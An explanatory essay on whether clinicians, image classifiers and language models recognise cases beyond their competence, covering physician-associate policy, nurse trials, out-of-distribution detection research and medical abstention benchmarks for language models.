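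The confusion over who had treated her may also have mattered. Relatives of patients who died told Leng they would have sought further help if they had known no doctor was involved. A patient who believes a GP has ruled out anything serious has less reason to seek further help.

Ryan describes misdiagnosing a 62-year-old woman who had stomach pain and vomiting after a takeaway meal. The woman's stomach was more tender than Ryan expected, but Ryan explained this away and diagnosed gastroenteritis. The woman died the next day of a perforated ulcer. Ryan argues that if she could make this mistake after 13 years of training, a PA with two years could be dangerous.

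The story could equally be used to argue that 13 years of training don't prevent such mistakes. But Ryan had enough experience to know roughly how tender a stomach with gastroenteritis should be, so she noticed that this one was different. Someone who had examined fewer stomachs might not have noticed. Ryan's error was that she didn't act on this reason for concern.

### Do PAs overrate themselves?

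Two GPs who commented on Ryan's article wrote that PAs "don't know what they don't know", which is Kruger and Dunning's theory. Another GP had been pleasantly surprised by how well PAs spotted warning signs. Leng's survey seems to support the critics. In general practice, 98% of PAs thought that PAs could appropriately diagnose illness, now or in future, but only 29% of doctors who had worked with them agreed. Most PAs (93%) said they were comfortable with all of their current work.

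But nobody compared these opinions with what happened to patients. Junior doctors compete with PAs for training opportunities, and PAs answered the survey while their profession was under attack. Leng suggests that PAs may have felt they had to prove their worth, and that the truth probably lies between the two groups' views. In interviews described by Greenhalgh and McKee, however, some PAs, especially in general practice, lacked confidence and worried about how much they were expected to know.

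A better test would record how sure PAs and GPs are about each patient and then follow the patients up. Neither review describes such a study.

### If a doctor makes the final diagnosis

The UK and Welsh governments accepted recommendations from the review, but the dispute continued. The PAs' union told LBC that thousands of its members were close to leaving the NHS. Some doctors thought Leng had been too lenient. One GP who commented on Pulse's article *No ‘convincing evidence’ to abolish physician associates, Leng review determines* asked why a ban on seeing undifferentiated patients should have any exceptions.

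Those exceptions depend on someone recognising that a patient has a minor ailment before the PA sees them. A sore calf or an upset stomach can sound minor over the telephone even when the cause is serious.

Leng has since drafted a national protocol. *BMA criticises proposals for PAs to see some undifferentiated patients* (Pye, 2026) reports that the draft lets PAs see undifferentiated patients (those whom nobody has assessed) as long as they work in a team led by a consultant, a senior hospital doctor, and a doctor makes the final diagnosis. The BMA replied that PAs must not assess, diagnose or manage these patients at all. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) has asked its members for comments.

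If a doctor does make every diagnosis, the PA no longer has to recognise which cases to hand over, but the doctor still relies on what the PA has noticed. If the PA doesn't look at the soles of a child's feet, the doctor may never hear about the spots there.

Checking every patient also uses up the GP time that PAs are supposed to save. In the 2011–12 research, a consultation cost £28.06 with a PA and £34.80 with a GP, but these figures left out the time GPs spent advising the PAs. Greenhalgh and McKee calculate that each minute of a GP's time would add about £3. The saving would disappear after just over two minutes. Some practices accept this cost. One GP told Ryan that a GP at his surgery supervises every contact with a patient. Another wrote that there is no time to discuss every patient, so supervising a PA always involves some risk.

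### Trials of nurses in place of doctors

The evidence about nurses is much better. The Cochrane review *Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care* (Laurant and colleagues, 2018) combined 18 randomised trials, all but one in rich countries. It concluded that care from nurses probably leads to similar or better health than care from doctors for a broad range of conditions. Patients were slightly more satisfied with nurses, whose consultations tended to be longer.

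These results are good evidence that nurses can do much of a GP's ordinary work. In many of the trials nurses could ask a doctor for help, so the results also suggest that they asked often enough to keep ordinary patients well. But some trials followed people who already had a diagnosis, such as diabetes, so the nurses did not have to do the hardest part, which is working out what is wrong. Most of the others were too small to show whether nurses missed rare illnesses.

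In one of the best-known studies, Kinnersley and colleagues (2000) compared nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) with GPs for 1,368 patients who wanted a same-day appointment. Suppose GPs miss a serious illness in one patient in 430, about as often as the Flemish doctors failed to refer a child with a serious infection, and nurses miss twice as many. With about 680 patients in each group, we would expect the GPs to miss one or two cases and the nurses to miss three. Chance alone could easily produce or hide a difference that small.

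The next table shows how large a trial must be to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| Serious illnesses missed by doctors | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 in 430 patients | about 10,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 patients | about 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 patients | about 235,000 |

Researchers would also have to find out what happened to all these patients, including those who went elsewhere for care. The trials therefore do not rule out that nurses miss twice as many rare, dangerous illnesses as doctors do, or half as many.

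### Nurse practitioners in emergency departments

Large databases can provide the sample sizes that trials lack. *The Productivity of Professions* (2022), a working paper by economists David Chan and Yiqun Chen, uses data from about 1.1 million visits to 44 emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration, which had recently allowed nurse practitioners to work without a doctor's supervision.

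Simply comparing nurse practitioners' patients with doctors' patients would be unfair, because staff may send the sicker patients to doctors. Chan and Chen instead used shift-to-shift variation in the number of nurse practitioners on duty. A patient who arrives when more of them are working is more likely to see one, for a reason unrelated to the patient's illness. If patients who arrive at comparable times are otherwise alike, differences in their outcomes should reflect who treated them.

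On average, nurse practitioners kept patients in the department 11% longer and raised the cost of care there by about 7%. Over the next 30 days, their patients also had 20% more hospital admissions that good earlier care might have prevented. The gap was wider for more complex patients.

Nurse practitioners also ordered more scans and asked specialists for advice more often, yet their patients had worse results. This suggests that they were less able to tell which patients needed the extra help. A difference in caution alone would not explain both findings, because more cautious clinicians should miss fewer cases and less cautious ones should ask for less help. Preventable admissions are only indirect evidence of this, though, because they can also result from poor treatment of a condition that the nurse recognised.

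The differences within each profession were larger than the average difference between the two. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would perform better than a randomly chosen doctor 38% of the time, compared with 50% if the professions were equal. This comparison includes cost as well as patients' health, so it does not rank clinicians by how well they recognise difficult cases.

### Danger signs

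In many poor countries, the only person available to see a sick child at a clinic is a nurse or health worker with little training. In the 1990s the World Health Organization and UNICEF developed the Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI) for these clinics. The standard IMCI training course lasts eleven days.

For a child between two months and five years old, the worker begins by checking for general danger signs:

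- the child cannot drink or breastfeed
- the child vomits everything
- the child has had convulsions during this illness
- the child is lethargic or unconscious

Then the worker asks about cough, diarrhoea, fever and ear problems, and puts each problem into a colour-coded class. Pink means urgent referral, yellow means treatment at the clinic, and green means care at home. If a child has a fever and either a danger sign or a stiff neck, the worker classifies the illness as "very severe febrile disease", gives a first dose of antibiotic and sends the child to hospital.

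This class covers meningitis, severe malaria and blood infections, and the worker doesn't need to know which of them the child has. The twenty-month-old girl with meningococcal disease would go to hospital if the worker classed her listlessness as lethargy. Vomiting twice would not be enough, because the sign in the protocol is vomiting everything. If she were still alert enough to watch what was happening around her, a worker following the protocol could keep her at the clinic or send her home.

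*Clinical signs that predict severe illness in children under age 2 months* (Young Infants Clinical Signs Study Group, 2008) tested how well a similar list of signs works for younger babies. Health workers in six countries recorded the signs, and paediatricians separately judged whether each baby needed hospital care. Any one of seven signs counted as a reason to refer.

| Age of baby | Sensitivity | Specificity |
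|---|---|---|
| Under 7 days | 85% | 75% |
| 7 to 59 days | 74% | 79% |

Flemish doctors referred only 12 of 21 children with serious infections at the first visit, a sensitivity of 57%. The comparison is very rough, because the babies assessed with the list were younger and much more likely to be seriously ill. The list also produced many more false alarms than the Flemish doctors' gut feeling. A false handover rate of 21 to 25% may be acceptable where many patients are gravely ill, but in an English general practice it would send hundreds of children to hospital for every few who needed to go.

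The list of danger signs only works if health workers use it. Krüger and colleagues (2017) analysed surveys of clinics in Namibia, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda and found that health workers often failed to check sick children for all the signs.

*How much does quality of child care vary between health workers with differing durations of training?* (Huicho et al., 2008) compared IMCI-trained workers in Bangladesh, Brazil, Tanzania and Uganda who had longer or shorter training beforehand. Longer training did not lead to better care, and in Brazil and Uganda the workers with shorter training did better. But the study judged care by how closely it followed the IMCI guidelines, so a doctor who departed from them for a good reason would have scored lower. Another limitation is that most of the children had common illnesses.

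### How much of general practice is following rules?

Results like these encourage the view that primary care needs far less training than doctors receive. On this view, GPs spend most of their time following rules about blood pressure, infections and referrals, which a nurse with a checklist, or a computer program, could follow as well. Doctors' long training hasn't stopped them from missing rare diseases, and their knowledge fades. *The relationship between clinical experience and quality of health care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed 62 studies, and in about half of them doctors with more years in practice did worse on every measure.

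The argument is convincing for patients whose problem is already clear. A nurse can adjust treatment for high blood pressure by following a protocol, and may follow it more closely than a busy GP. But a clinician has to decide which protocol fits the patient before following it. A protocol for a sprained calf, for example, may not help someone whose calf pain has another cause.

Doctors miss rare diseases, but people with less training may miss more of them. Ryan missed a perforated ulcer, but we can't infer from that how many such patients a less experienced clinician would send home. The studies of experience mostly measured knowledge and adherence to guidelines, so they provide little evidence about whether doctors notice when the guidelines don't fit a patient.

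Lists of danger signs can make up for some of this missing knowledge, and a rule about calf pain with breathlessness might have saved Emily Chesterton. They work best when the signs are few and most healthy people don't have them. A list for adults that included back pain and tiredness, the early signs of some cancers, would flag a large share of patients, and someone would still have to choose among them.

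### What the extra years seem to buy

Longer training seems most useful for this choice among unclear cases. *The Leng review* reports that newly qualified PAs did about as well as newly qualified doctors in several areas, but significantly worse in diagnosis, particularly in complex care. Leng suggests that unusual symptoms call for analytical reasoning, which doctors spend more time learning. In unpublished research from one university, final-year PA students performed about as well as fourth-year medical students.

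The General Medical Council, which regulates both doctors and physician associates (PAs), compared what each should know on qualifying. Recognising complexity and uncertainty was among the areas where the requirements differed most. The PA requirements put much more emphasis on working with a supervisor and knowing when to ask for help. Judging by these requirements, PAs learn more than doctors about the duty to pass on difficult cases, but less about how to recognise them.

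Doctors' organisations argue that long training equips doctors to manage uncertainty and decide when to escalate, as the RCP does in its 2026 statement *Patients should always be clear about who is providing their care*. Chan and Chen's results support this on average, at least for emergency departments. But doctors also miss many of the cases they should pass on, and no amount of training can help them tell such a case from one they can handle when both patients show the same signs.

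Because the professions overlap, a clinician's qualification is also a weak guide to how well that person recognises their limits. A health system that lets all doctors, and only doctors, see patients with undiagnosed problems will exclude some people who would recognise their limits better than some of those doctors. To identify them, it would have to follow up the patients each clinician chose not to refer.

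## Can an image classifier tell that it has never seen a condition?

Researchers can test an image classifier's ability to detect unfamiliar conditions more directly than a doctor's, because they know exactly which conditions the classifier was trained on. They can leave some conditions out of the training data, then test the classifier on them and count how often it flags them as unfamiliar. Researchers at Google did this with skin diseases in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021).

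Roy and Ren (2022) describe the problem in *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn’t Know?*. In an earlier study of skin disease, hundreds of rare conditions together made up about 20% of cases, but each was too rare for a program to learn to name. For the new study, the researchers collected 26 common conditions with at least 100 cases each, and 199 rare ones, some with a single case. They used 68 of the rare conditions in training and 66 to adjust the method, and kept 65 for the final test, which contained 1,192 cases of conditions the program had learned and 937 cases of conditions it had never seen.

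An input of a kind absent from the training data is *out-of-distribution*, and spotting such inputs is *out-of-distribution detection*. For a program that classifies skin diseases, a photograph of a cat is easy to spot, but a rare rash absent from the training data is much harder because it differs only in detail from the common rashes the program was trained on.

### How a program becomes sure of a wrong answer

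Suppose a program has learned three conditions, eczema, psoriasis and ringworm. It receives a photograph of an early skin lymphoma, a rare cancer that can look like eczema. The program first turns the photograph into a long list of numbers, called *features*, which respond to edges, colours, textures and more complicated patterns. For each of the three conditions it multiplies the features by a set of weights and adds up the results. Suppose the totals are 6 for eczema, 2 for psoriasis and 1 for ringworm. The program then raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each total and divides by the sum, so that the results add up to 100%. For eczema this gives

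*e*⁶ / (*e*⁶ + *e*² + *e*¹) ≈ 403.4 / 413.5 ≈ 98%.

As with the program that knew only three childhood infections, no probability is left for "none of these". The formula also uses only the differences between the totals, so totals of 0, −4 and −5 would give 98% for eczema too. A photograph that matches eczema weakly and the other two even less can therefore get the same probability of eczema as one that matches it strongly.

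Training doesn't correct this. It adjusts the program's weights to raise the probability of the right answer, but only on photographs of eczema, psoriasis and ringworm. The program learns what separates these three from each other, but not necessarily what separates eczema from lymphoma. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a program trained only on cars and trucks. It may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars.

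A medical image classifier can be more confident about unfamiliar objects than familiar ones. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to name the instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. When it labelled a familiar instrument as a grasper, its average confidence was 79%. They then tested it on robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs, which were not in its training data. It labelled many of these as graspers too, with an average confidence of 94%.

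### Four kinds of alarm

The simplest method is to hand a case over when the highest class probability falls below a threshold. This is easy to add to an existing program, and it works when an unseen condition resembles several known ones about equally, because the probability is then spread among them. It fails for the lymphoma, where the highest probability was 98%.

Another kind of alarm ignores the probabilities and measures how far the photograph lies from the training data. Suppose one feature averages 10 in photographs of eczema and typically varies by 2 either way. A photograph with a value of 16 is then three typical variations from the average. A program has many features, some of which rise and fall together, so a common version uses the *Mahalanobis distance*, which allows for both. If *z* is the photograph's list of features, *μ* the average list for a known condition, and Σ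 a table of how much the features vary and how they vary together, the squared distance is

(*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*).

The program calculates this distance for every known condition and flags the image if even the nearest condition is too far away. Unlike the highest probability, the distance can distinguish a weak match from a strong one. But it is based on features the program learned for telling known conditions apart, so the program may place the lymphoma close to eczema.

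Both alarms need only examples of the known conditions, while a *reject class* also uses examples of rare ones. The developers put all the rare conditions they have into one extra class, "something else", and train the program to recognise them as members of that class. They hope it will also choose this class for rare conditions it has never met. One difficulty is that the diseases in the class may have little in common except being rare.

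The Google researchers' own method, *hierarchical outlier detection*, gives each of the 68 rare training conditions its own class alongside the 26 common ones. Training penalises the program for putting too little probability on the right condition, and separately for putting too little on the right group, common or rare. To decide whether to raise an alarm, the program adds up the probabilities of all 68 rare conditions. If it gives a photograph 40% for eczema and spreads the other 60% thinly over the rare conditions, eczema is the most likely single answer, but a rare condition of some kind is more likely still. The program can therefore refer the case without identifying the condition. This resembles a GP referring a patient because nothing familiar fits, though the program needed examples of rare diseases to learn to do it.

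### How well the alarms worked

The study's main measure is the *AUROC*, the area under a curve that plots cases caught against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case of an unseen condition gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen case of a known one. An alarm that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect one has 100%.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
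| Highest class probability | 72.1% |
| Reject class | 75.6% |
| Hierarchical outlier detection | 79.4% |
| Best ensemble | 83% |

The best ensemble combined several programs that differed in their training method and in the images used for their preliminary training. The hierarchical method beat the reject class by 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points with all four kinds of preliminary training that Roy and Ren report, so the improvement looks real, though it is modest.

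The false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95% is more useful than the AUROC, which doesn't measure how many patients the program would miss. This rate was 61.4% for the best ensemble, but the study doesn't specify whether known or unseen cases count as positive, and researchers use both definitions. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) treats known classes as positive, so a false positive is an unseen case that the program accepts as known. In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022), a high false positive rate means that the program flags many known cases as unseen.

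The choice matters a great deal for the generalist with 1,000 patients. Suppose it has never seen the conditions of its 100 out-of-scope patients and would diagnose the other 900 correctly.

| | Out-of-scope patients caught | Missed | Needless handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| If unseen conditions are positive | 95 | 5 | 553 |
| If known conditions are positive | 39 | 61 | 45 |
| Moderate generalist, for comparison | 90 | 10 | 90 |

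If the study counts unseen conditions as positives, the program catches nearly all of them but sends almost two-thirds of all patients to a specialist. If it counts known conditions as positives, the program refers far fewer patients but misses most of those who needed a specialist. The first reading is somewhat more likely, because the study's alarm score rises with the chance of a rare condition and Roy and Ren set their thresholds by the share of unseen cases caught.

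The uncertainty matters less than it seems, because both rows may describe the same alarm at different thresholds. If the alarm scores for known and unseen conditions follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 83% implies a false positive rate of about 62% at a true positive rate of 95%, whichever group counts as positive. That is very close to the reported figure. Under the same assumption, an alarm that caught 90 of the 100 unseen cases would also flag 47% of the known ones. If it flagged only 10% of the known cases, it would catch about 53 of the 100. It would need an AUROC of about 96.5% to match the moderate generalist.

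Suppose again that an error is 50 times as bad as a handover. The threshold that catches 95 patients gives a total loss of about 900, slightly better than the 1,000 from sending everyone to a specialist. The threshold that catches 39 gives a loss of more than 3,100. Both threshold losses would be higher in practice, because a real program also gets some known conditions wrong.

Roy and Ren set a penalty of 1 for any wrong diagnosis, 0.5 for a needless handover and 0 for a justified one. If *q* is the chance that a patient has an unseen condition, and we ignore mistakes among the known ones, the average penalty is *q* for keeping the patient and 0.5 × (1 − *q*) for handing the patient over. The program should therefore hand over only patients for whom *q* is above one-third. It would keep a patient with a one-in-four chance of an unseen disease, which could be a cancer. If a missed case were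 50 times as bad as a needless handover, the cutoff would be about 2%. Roy and Ren describe their penalties as a simplification, and the hierarchical method had a lower penalty than the reject class at every threshold they compared.

### Results since 2021

Image classifiers have improved a lot in the five years since the Google study, but their ability to detect unseen skin diseases seems to have improved much less. In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lai, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained programs on 40 skin conditions and tested them on another 158. Eight existing methods had AUROCs between 63% and 72%, and their own method reached 73.3%.

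The method starts from CLIP, a program trained to match pictures with captions, and analyses each photograph at several magnifications. It learns to make low-confidence predictions on small patches from the edges of known lesions, where diseased and normal skin meet. These patches stand in for unknown diseases because they look more like a lesion than plain background does, so the method needs no examples of rare diseases.

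Lai and colleagues' 73.3% can't be compared fairly with Google's 83%, because their programs had to distinguish more conditions, had no real rare diseases to learn from, and were tested on different photographs. The same eight existing methods did much better on microscope images of tissue, with AUROCs of 84% to 89%. The programs named known tissue types correctly at least 95% of the time, compared with 63% to 77% for known skin conditions. Skin conditions look so alike that the programs had trouble telling known ones apart and noticing new ones.

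*Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) looks for changes in directions in which the features of known images hardly vary. It reports a clear lead over several older methods on skin images that resemble one another.

Some impressive results measure something other than a classifier's ability to recognise unfamiliar conditions. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 methods for flagging unfamiliar images on microscope images of tumour cells, videos of surgery, and brain scans. The averages below are for unfamiliar images that resemble the familiar ones.

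| Alarm | AUROC | Unfamiliar images that pass when 95% of familiar ones do |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 53% | 92% |
| ViM (distance and class scores combined) | 81% | 49% |
| MDSEns (distance at many stages of processing) | 96% | 12% |

The highest class probability was nearly useless. It caught 8% of the unfamiliar images, while flagging 5% of all images at random would have caught 5%. MDSEns caught 96%, which is roughly what the moderate generalist would need, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this result may be misleading. MDSEns also measures distance at the early stages of processing, which respond to simple features such as edges and colours, and these change whenever a laboratory uses a different scanner or stain.

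In one test on tumour cells, MDSEns separated unfamiliar cells from familiar ones almost perfectly when the unfamiliar cells were of another type, from another species, and came from a different scanner and institution. In another, the unfamiliar cells were of another type but came from the same species, scanner and institution, and it did much worse. Recognising that a patient has an unfamiliar rare disease is like the second test, because the clinic photographs every patient with the same camera.

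Gutbrod and colleagues also gave MDSEns an advantage by adjusting it with some images from the same unfamiliar datasets they later tested it on. A clinic can't do that for a disease nobody has thought of. The rare conditions in the Google study's test were different from those in training, so its lower figure is more informative.

Greater accuracy on familiar cases seems to help an image classifier notice unfamiliar ones, but only up to a point. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares versions of a classifier trained in different ways. As accuracy on the known classes rises across these versions, the false positive rate of their alarms for unfamiliar images first falls and then rises again.

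### Uncertain, unfamiliar and wrong

Li and colleagues think that better versions of these alarms won't solve the problem. An alarm based on probabilities detects whether the program is uncertain which known label to choose, and one based on distance detects whether the image's features are unusual. Neither directly tests whether the image comes from a class absent from training, and Li and colleagues describe cases in which the alarms give the wrong result.

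A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar image. Many ordinary photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is correct and the classifier divides the probability between them. Alarms based on probabilities distinguished such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. A patient with both eczema and ringworm might trigger the alarm for the same reason.

A classifier can also give an unfamiliar image features similar to those of the images it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Nothing in its training required it to separate cats from dogs, and its features for the two largely overlapped. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 54%, barely better than chance.

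They also tried to work out how much of the error was unavoidable. They trained a second program to separate known from unfamiliar images, giving it the features of both and labels showing which were which. Real detectors don't have this advantage because nobody can label the unfamiliar images in advance. Any error that remains must come from features that look the same for both groups. This error shrank slowly as models got larger and trained on more images. Even the largest model tested, trained on images from across the internet, fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult test. Real detectors fell considerably further short, mostly because they have no way to identify in advance which features will matter.

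Averaging several programs doesn't remove the problem either, although it helped in the Google study. Programs often disagree because they have had too little data to settle the answer. With more photographs of known conditions, they come to agree, even about the lymphoma. Li and colleagues found that an alarm based on this kind of uncertainty got worse as the amount of familiar training data grew.

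A reject class addresses the problem more directly, but researchers found that it works only if the training examples of "something else" resemble what the program meets later. They trained a program to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It rejected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the classes it had learned to recognise. This may explain why Google's method worked better than the simplest alarm, and why the improvement was limited. Some rare skin diseases probably resemble one of the 68 rare diseases in its training, but others may look more like a common condition such as eczema.

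A clinic needs to refer the patients whom the program would misdiagnose, and even an alarm that caught every unfamiliar image would not pick out exactly those patients. A photograph from a new camera is unfamiliar, but the program may still diagnose it correctly, and flagging every such photograph would overwhelm the specialists with referrals. Li and colleagues also found that training a program to be unsure about unfamiliar images lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar ones. Making the program more cautious about new diseases could therefore make it worse at recognising eczema in poor light.

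The gap is smaller for an unseen condition, because a program can't name a disease that isn't among its possible answers. Its diagnosis will always be wrong, although it might still recommend the right treatment. Failing to detect unseen conditions therefore matters, but a detector for them has to work alongside a separate check for mistakes about known conditions.

### When can this kind of detection be learned?

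Even a large number of photographs of known conditions may not teach a program to recognise when a condition is new to it. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied this problem using a standard theory in which a task is learnable if, given enough examples, some method will very probably come close to the best possible result. They found a condition that must hold for such detection to be learnable, and proved that in several settings no method can succeed.

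Suppose that some eczemas and some lymphomas look the same in photographs. The best rule is to flag all of these photographs if lymphoma is fairly common, but it may be to accept them all if lymphoma is extremely rare. The training data contain only known conditions, which don't include lymphoma, so they are the same in both cases. Any method will therefore learn the same rule, which will be wrong in at least one of them. No number of extra eczema photographs would help, because they don't show how common lymphoma is or what it looks like.

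Fang and colleagues leave open the possibility of detection, because some of the conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. For example, the problem with the shared photographs would not arise if unseen diseases always looked clearly different from known ones.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, which roughly requires one number of examples to be enough for every version of a problem, from non-uniform learnability, which lets the number depend on the version. Several cases that are not learnable under the first requirement are learnable under the second, weaker one. For the learnable cases, they provide methods and estimate how many examples are needed. This is encouraging in theory, but a hospital would still have to know which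 version of the problem it faced, and that depends partly on diseases it has no pictures of.

### Failures inside a known condition

An alarm for unseen conditions also can't be expected to catch a rare form of a condition the program has seen. Lung cancer, for example, includes tumours that look quite different on a scan. If one form is rare, a program can miss most cases of it and still have excellent results for lung cancer overall. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call this *hidden stratification*, because the classes contain groups nobody has labelled.

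Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' most worrying example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain, a tube that lets air out of the chest. They examined a program that looked for signs of disease in chest X-rays. Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 87%, which matched a well-known earlier result. A radiologist then reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the cases it had missed had no chest drain.

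| Pneumothorax cases | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 87% |
| With a chest drain | 94% |
| Without a chest drain | 77% |

The program had apparently learned to detect the drain, which was a good clue in these data because 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one. But patients with a drain are already being treated, and the program worked worst for untreated patients, who can die of the condition.

A program that is very good overall can also have this problem. Another program found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total but about a third of those the program missed. Doctors are unlikely to overlook a badly displaced fracture, so they could most use a program's help with the subtle ones.

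Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for such groups. Experts can list the important forms of a disease in advance and label the test cases accordingly, but they may leave one out. A specialist can search the program's errors for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the drains, but a very rare form may not produce enough errors to reveal one. A computer can also group cases of one disease by similar features and compare the groups' error rates. This worked fairly well for pneumothorax, where 84% of cases in the low-error group had a drain, compared with 17% in the high-error group. It found no useful division among X-rays of arms and hands.

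Sorting by features has a more general weakness. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages programs to ignore differences that don't affect the label. A difference in how a hospital takes its X-rays may therefore leave little trace in the features, even if it makes the program less accurate. Such differences can also be too small to trigger an alarm based on distance. Hospital records may not help, since they can lack the detail that separates the patients for whom the program works from those for whom it fails. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes a way to find such groups when the records are incomplete, and notes that most methods for improving results in the worst-off group assume the groups are already known.

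## Do language models say when a medical case is beyond them?

A language model can name diseases that an image classifier cannot, because it can write any word. The skin program had only three possible answers, and "lymphoma" was not one of them. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, then train it further to give answers that people find helpful. The collection includes textbooks, research papers and case reports, which describe rare diseases far more often than a GP sees them.

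A language model is more likely to fail when the description is thin or misleading, so the cases beyond it need not be rare ones. If a mother types that her daughter is hot, sleepy and has been sick twice, the model receives the same words whether the girl has a virus or meningococcal disease, and it can't check her skin for a rash. But it may have learned from published studies how often children with these symptoms turn out to be dangerously ill, which a GP can hardly learn from practice.

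### Rare diseases in a simulation

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) shows how well these models can handle unusual diseases. It has a language model play a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, ask questions and choose tests. Microsoft's researchers tried it on 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published with their solutions. The system starts with a short summary of the patient and has to request every other finding from a second program that holds the case file. Each visit and test adds to the bill.

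The results appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The figures below come from IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, and the business magazine Inc. Russia.

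| | Complex cases solved | Emergency department cases solved |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 36% | 47% |
| GPT-5 alone | 79% | about the same as with MAI-DxO |
| GPT-5 with MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 72% | about 85% |
| GPT-5.5 with MAI-DxO | almost 87% | about 85% |

Most of the accuracy comes from the language model itself. The panel of imaginary doctors raised GPT-5's accuracy on the complex cases by about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost per case from $8,400 to about $5,400. It helped weaker models more, raising the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46% to nearly 69%.

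The comparison with doctors is less impressive because the doctors were GPs and general internists working alone with reference materials. Specialists or teams usually take on cases like these, as UA.News points out. A GP who solved only 36% of them might still have referred every one, which is what a patient needs from a GP in such cases. The test scored only the diagnosis and gave no credit for recognising that a case needed a specialist.

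At 83% accuracy, MAI-DxO got about 51 of the 304 complex cases wrong, but that score doesn't show whether it was less confident in those answers. None of the cases had a cold as the correct diagnosis, either. A system that readily suggests rare diseases will do well on such a test, but it could needlessly hand over many ordinary patients.

The simulation also leaves out the work of gathering the findings. The program with the case file answers in a doctor's words, and it can report spots on a child's feet only because a doctor looked there. In an ordinary consultation, the system would depend on what the patient or a nurse noticed.

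Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes another study in *Science*, which tested an OpenAI model on real cases from a Boston emergency department at three points between arrival and admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. But the department had already treated these patients, so the model's answers did not affect their care. Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which consenting patients will receive MAI-DxO's recommendations alongside the usual care.

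### Offering the model a way out

Researchers can test recognition more directly by giving a model a medical question that it ought not to answer. *Abstention* means declining to answer. A handover requires abstaining and also passing the case to someone else, so a system that never abstains will never hand over a case.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, took about 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half from American licensing exams and half from a commercial question bank for doctors. They prepared each question in four versions:

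- the original
- the original with an extra option to abstain
- a version without the fact that matters most for the answer
- a version without that fact but with the option to abstain

A language model selected which fact to remove from each question. In a question about a patient with a headache, a fever and a stiff neck, it might delete the stiff neck. A sensible test-taker should abstain much more often once the decisive fact is gone. Machcha and colleagues gave the questions to about twenty models, from very small ones to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

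Adding the option to abstain reduced most models' certainty in their answers much more than removing the fact needed to answer the question did. Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step made little difference, and Alibaba's Qwen models abstained slightly less with their built-in reasoning switched on.

Human annotators then checked a small sample of the Qwen models' responses and judged that a clinician should abstain on 38 of 49 questions with a missing fact. The models abstained on five of those 38, a sensitivity of 13%, and on two of the 11 questions that a clinician could have answered, or 18%. In this small sample, they were therefore no better than chance at choosing when to abstain. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the models rarely abstained without need, because five of their seven abstentions were justified.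 But abstaining was right for 78% of the questions, so a model that picked seven at random would have done about as well.

The instructions may have encouraged guessing, because they told the models that exactly one option was correct and asked them to make their best effort to select it. A person given the same instructions would probably guess too.

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter design. It replaced the correct answer with a way of declining, so that every diagnosis or treatment on the list was wrong. It tested 17 models: 15 that anyone can download, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o and the chat version of GPT-5.2. The questions came from Indian entrance exams, American licensing exams and real, complicated cases from *JAMA* and its sister journals. The table shows GPT-5.2's results on the real cases when the options were three wrong answers and one way of declining.

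| Wording of the way out | How often GPT-5.2 chose it | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| "None of the above" | about 50% | 25% |
| "I don't know" | 25% | 25% |
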